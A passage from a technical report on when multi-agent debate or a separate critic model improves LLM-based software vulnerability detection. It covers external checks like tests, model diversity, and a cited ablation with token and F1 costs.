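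The second condition is an outside check, such as a compiler or a test. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Accuracy then moves towards

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the limit is 67%, so discussion helps agents that start below 67% accuracy and harms those that start above it. A reliable check blocks changes from right to wrong, which pushes *b* towards zero and the limit towards 100%. Security has unusually good checks because a test can show whether a program crashes. But a single agent can run the same test, as Big Sleep does, so both sides need access to it for a fair comparison.

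The third condition is that the agents run on models that make different mistakes. Refute-or-Promote, which uses a critic from another company, and ReasonVul, which uses three models, both meet this condition. A vote among different models gives part of the same benefit without discussion, so a debate also has to outperform that vote.

No known 2026 test of vulnerability detection compares a debate or a critic with a single current reasoning model given the same budget. VulnAgent-R2 comes closest for a critic. Adding its sceptic raised F1 by 0.033 and used 7% more tokens. A single agent is unlikely to gain that much from 7% more reasoning, so this is the best evidence that a critic can be worth the extra tokens in vulnerability detection. However, the result comes from an ablation on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model without built-in reasoning. A model that already checks its own claims before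 answering may gain less from a separate sceptic.
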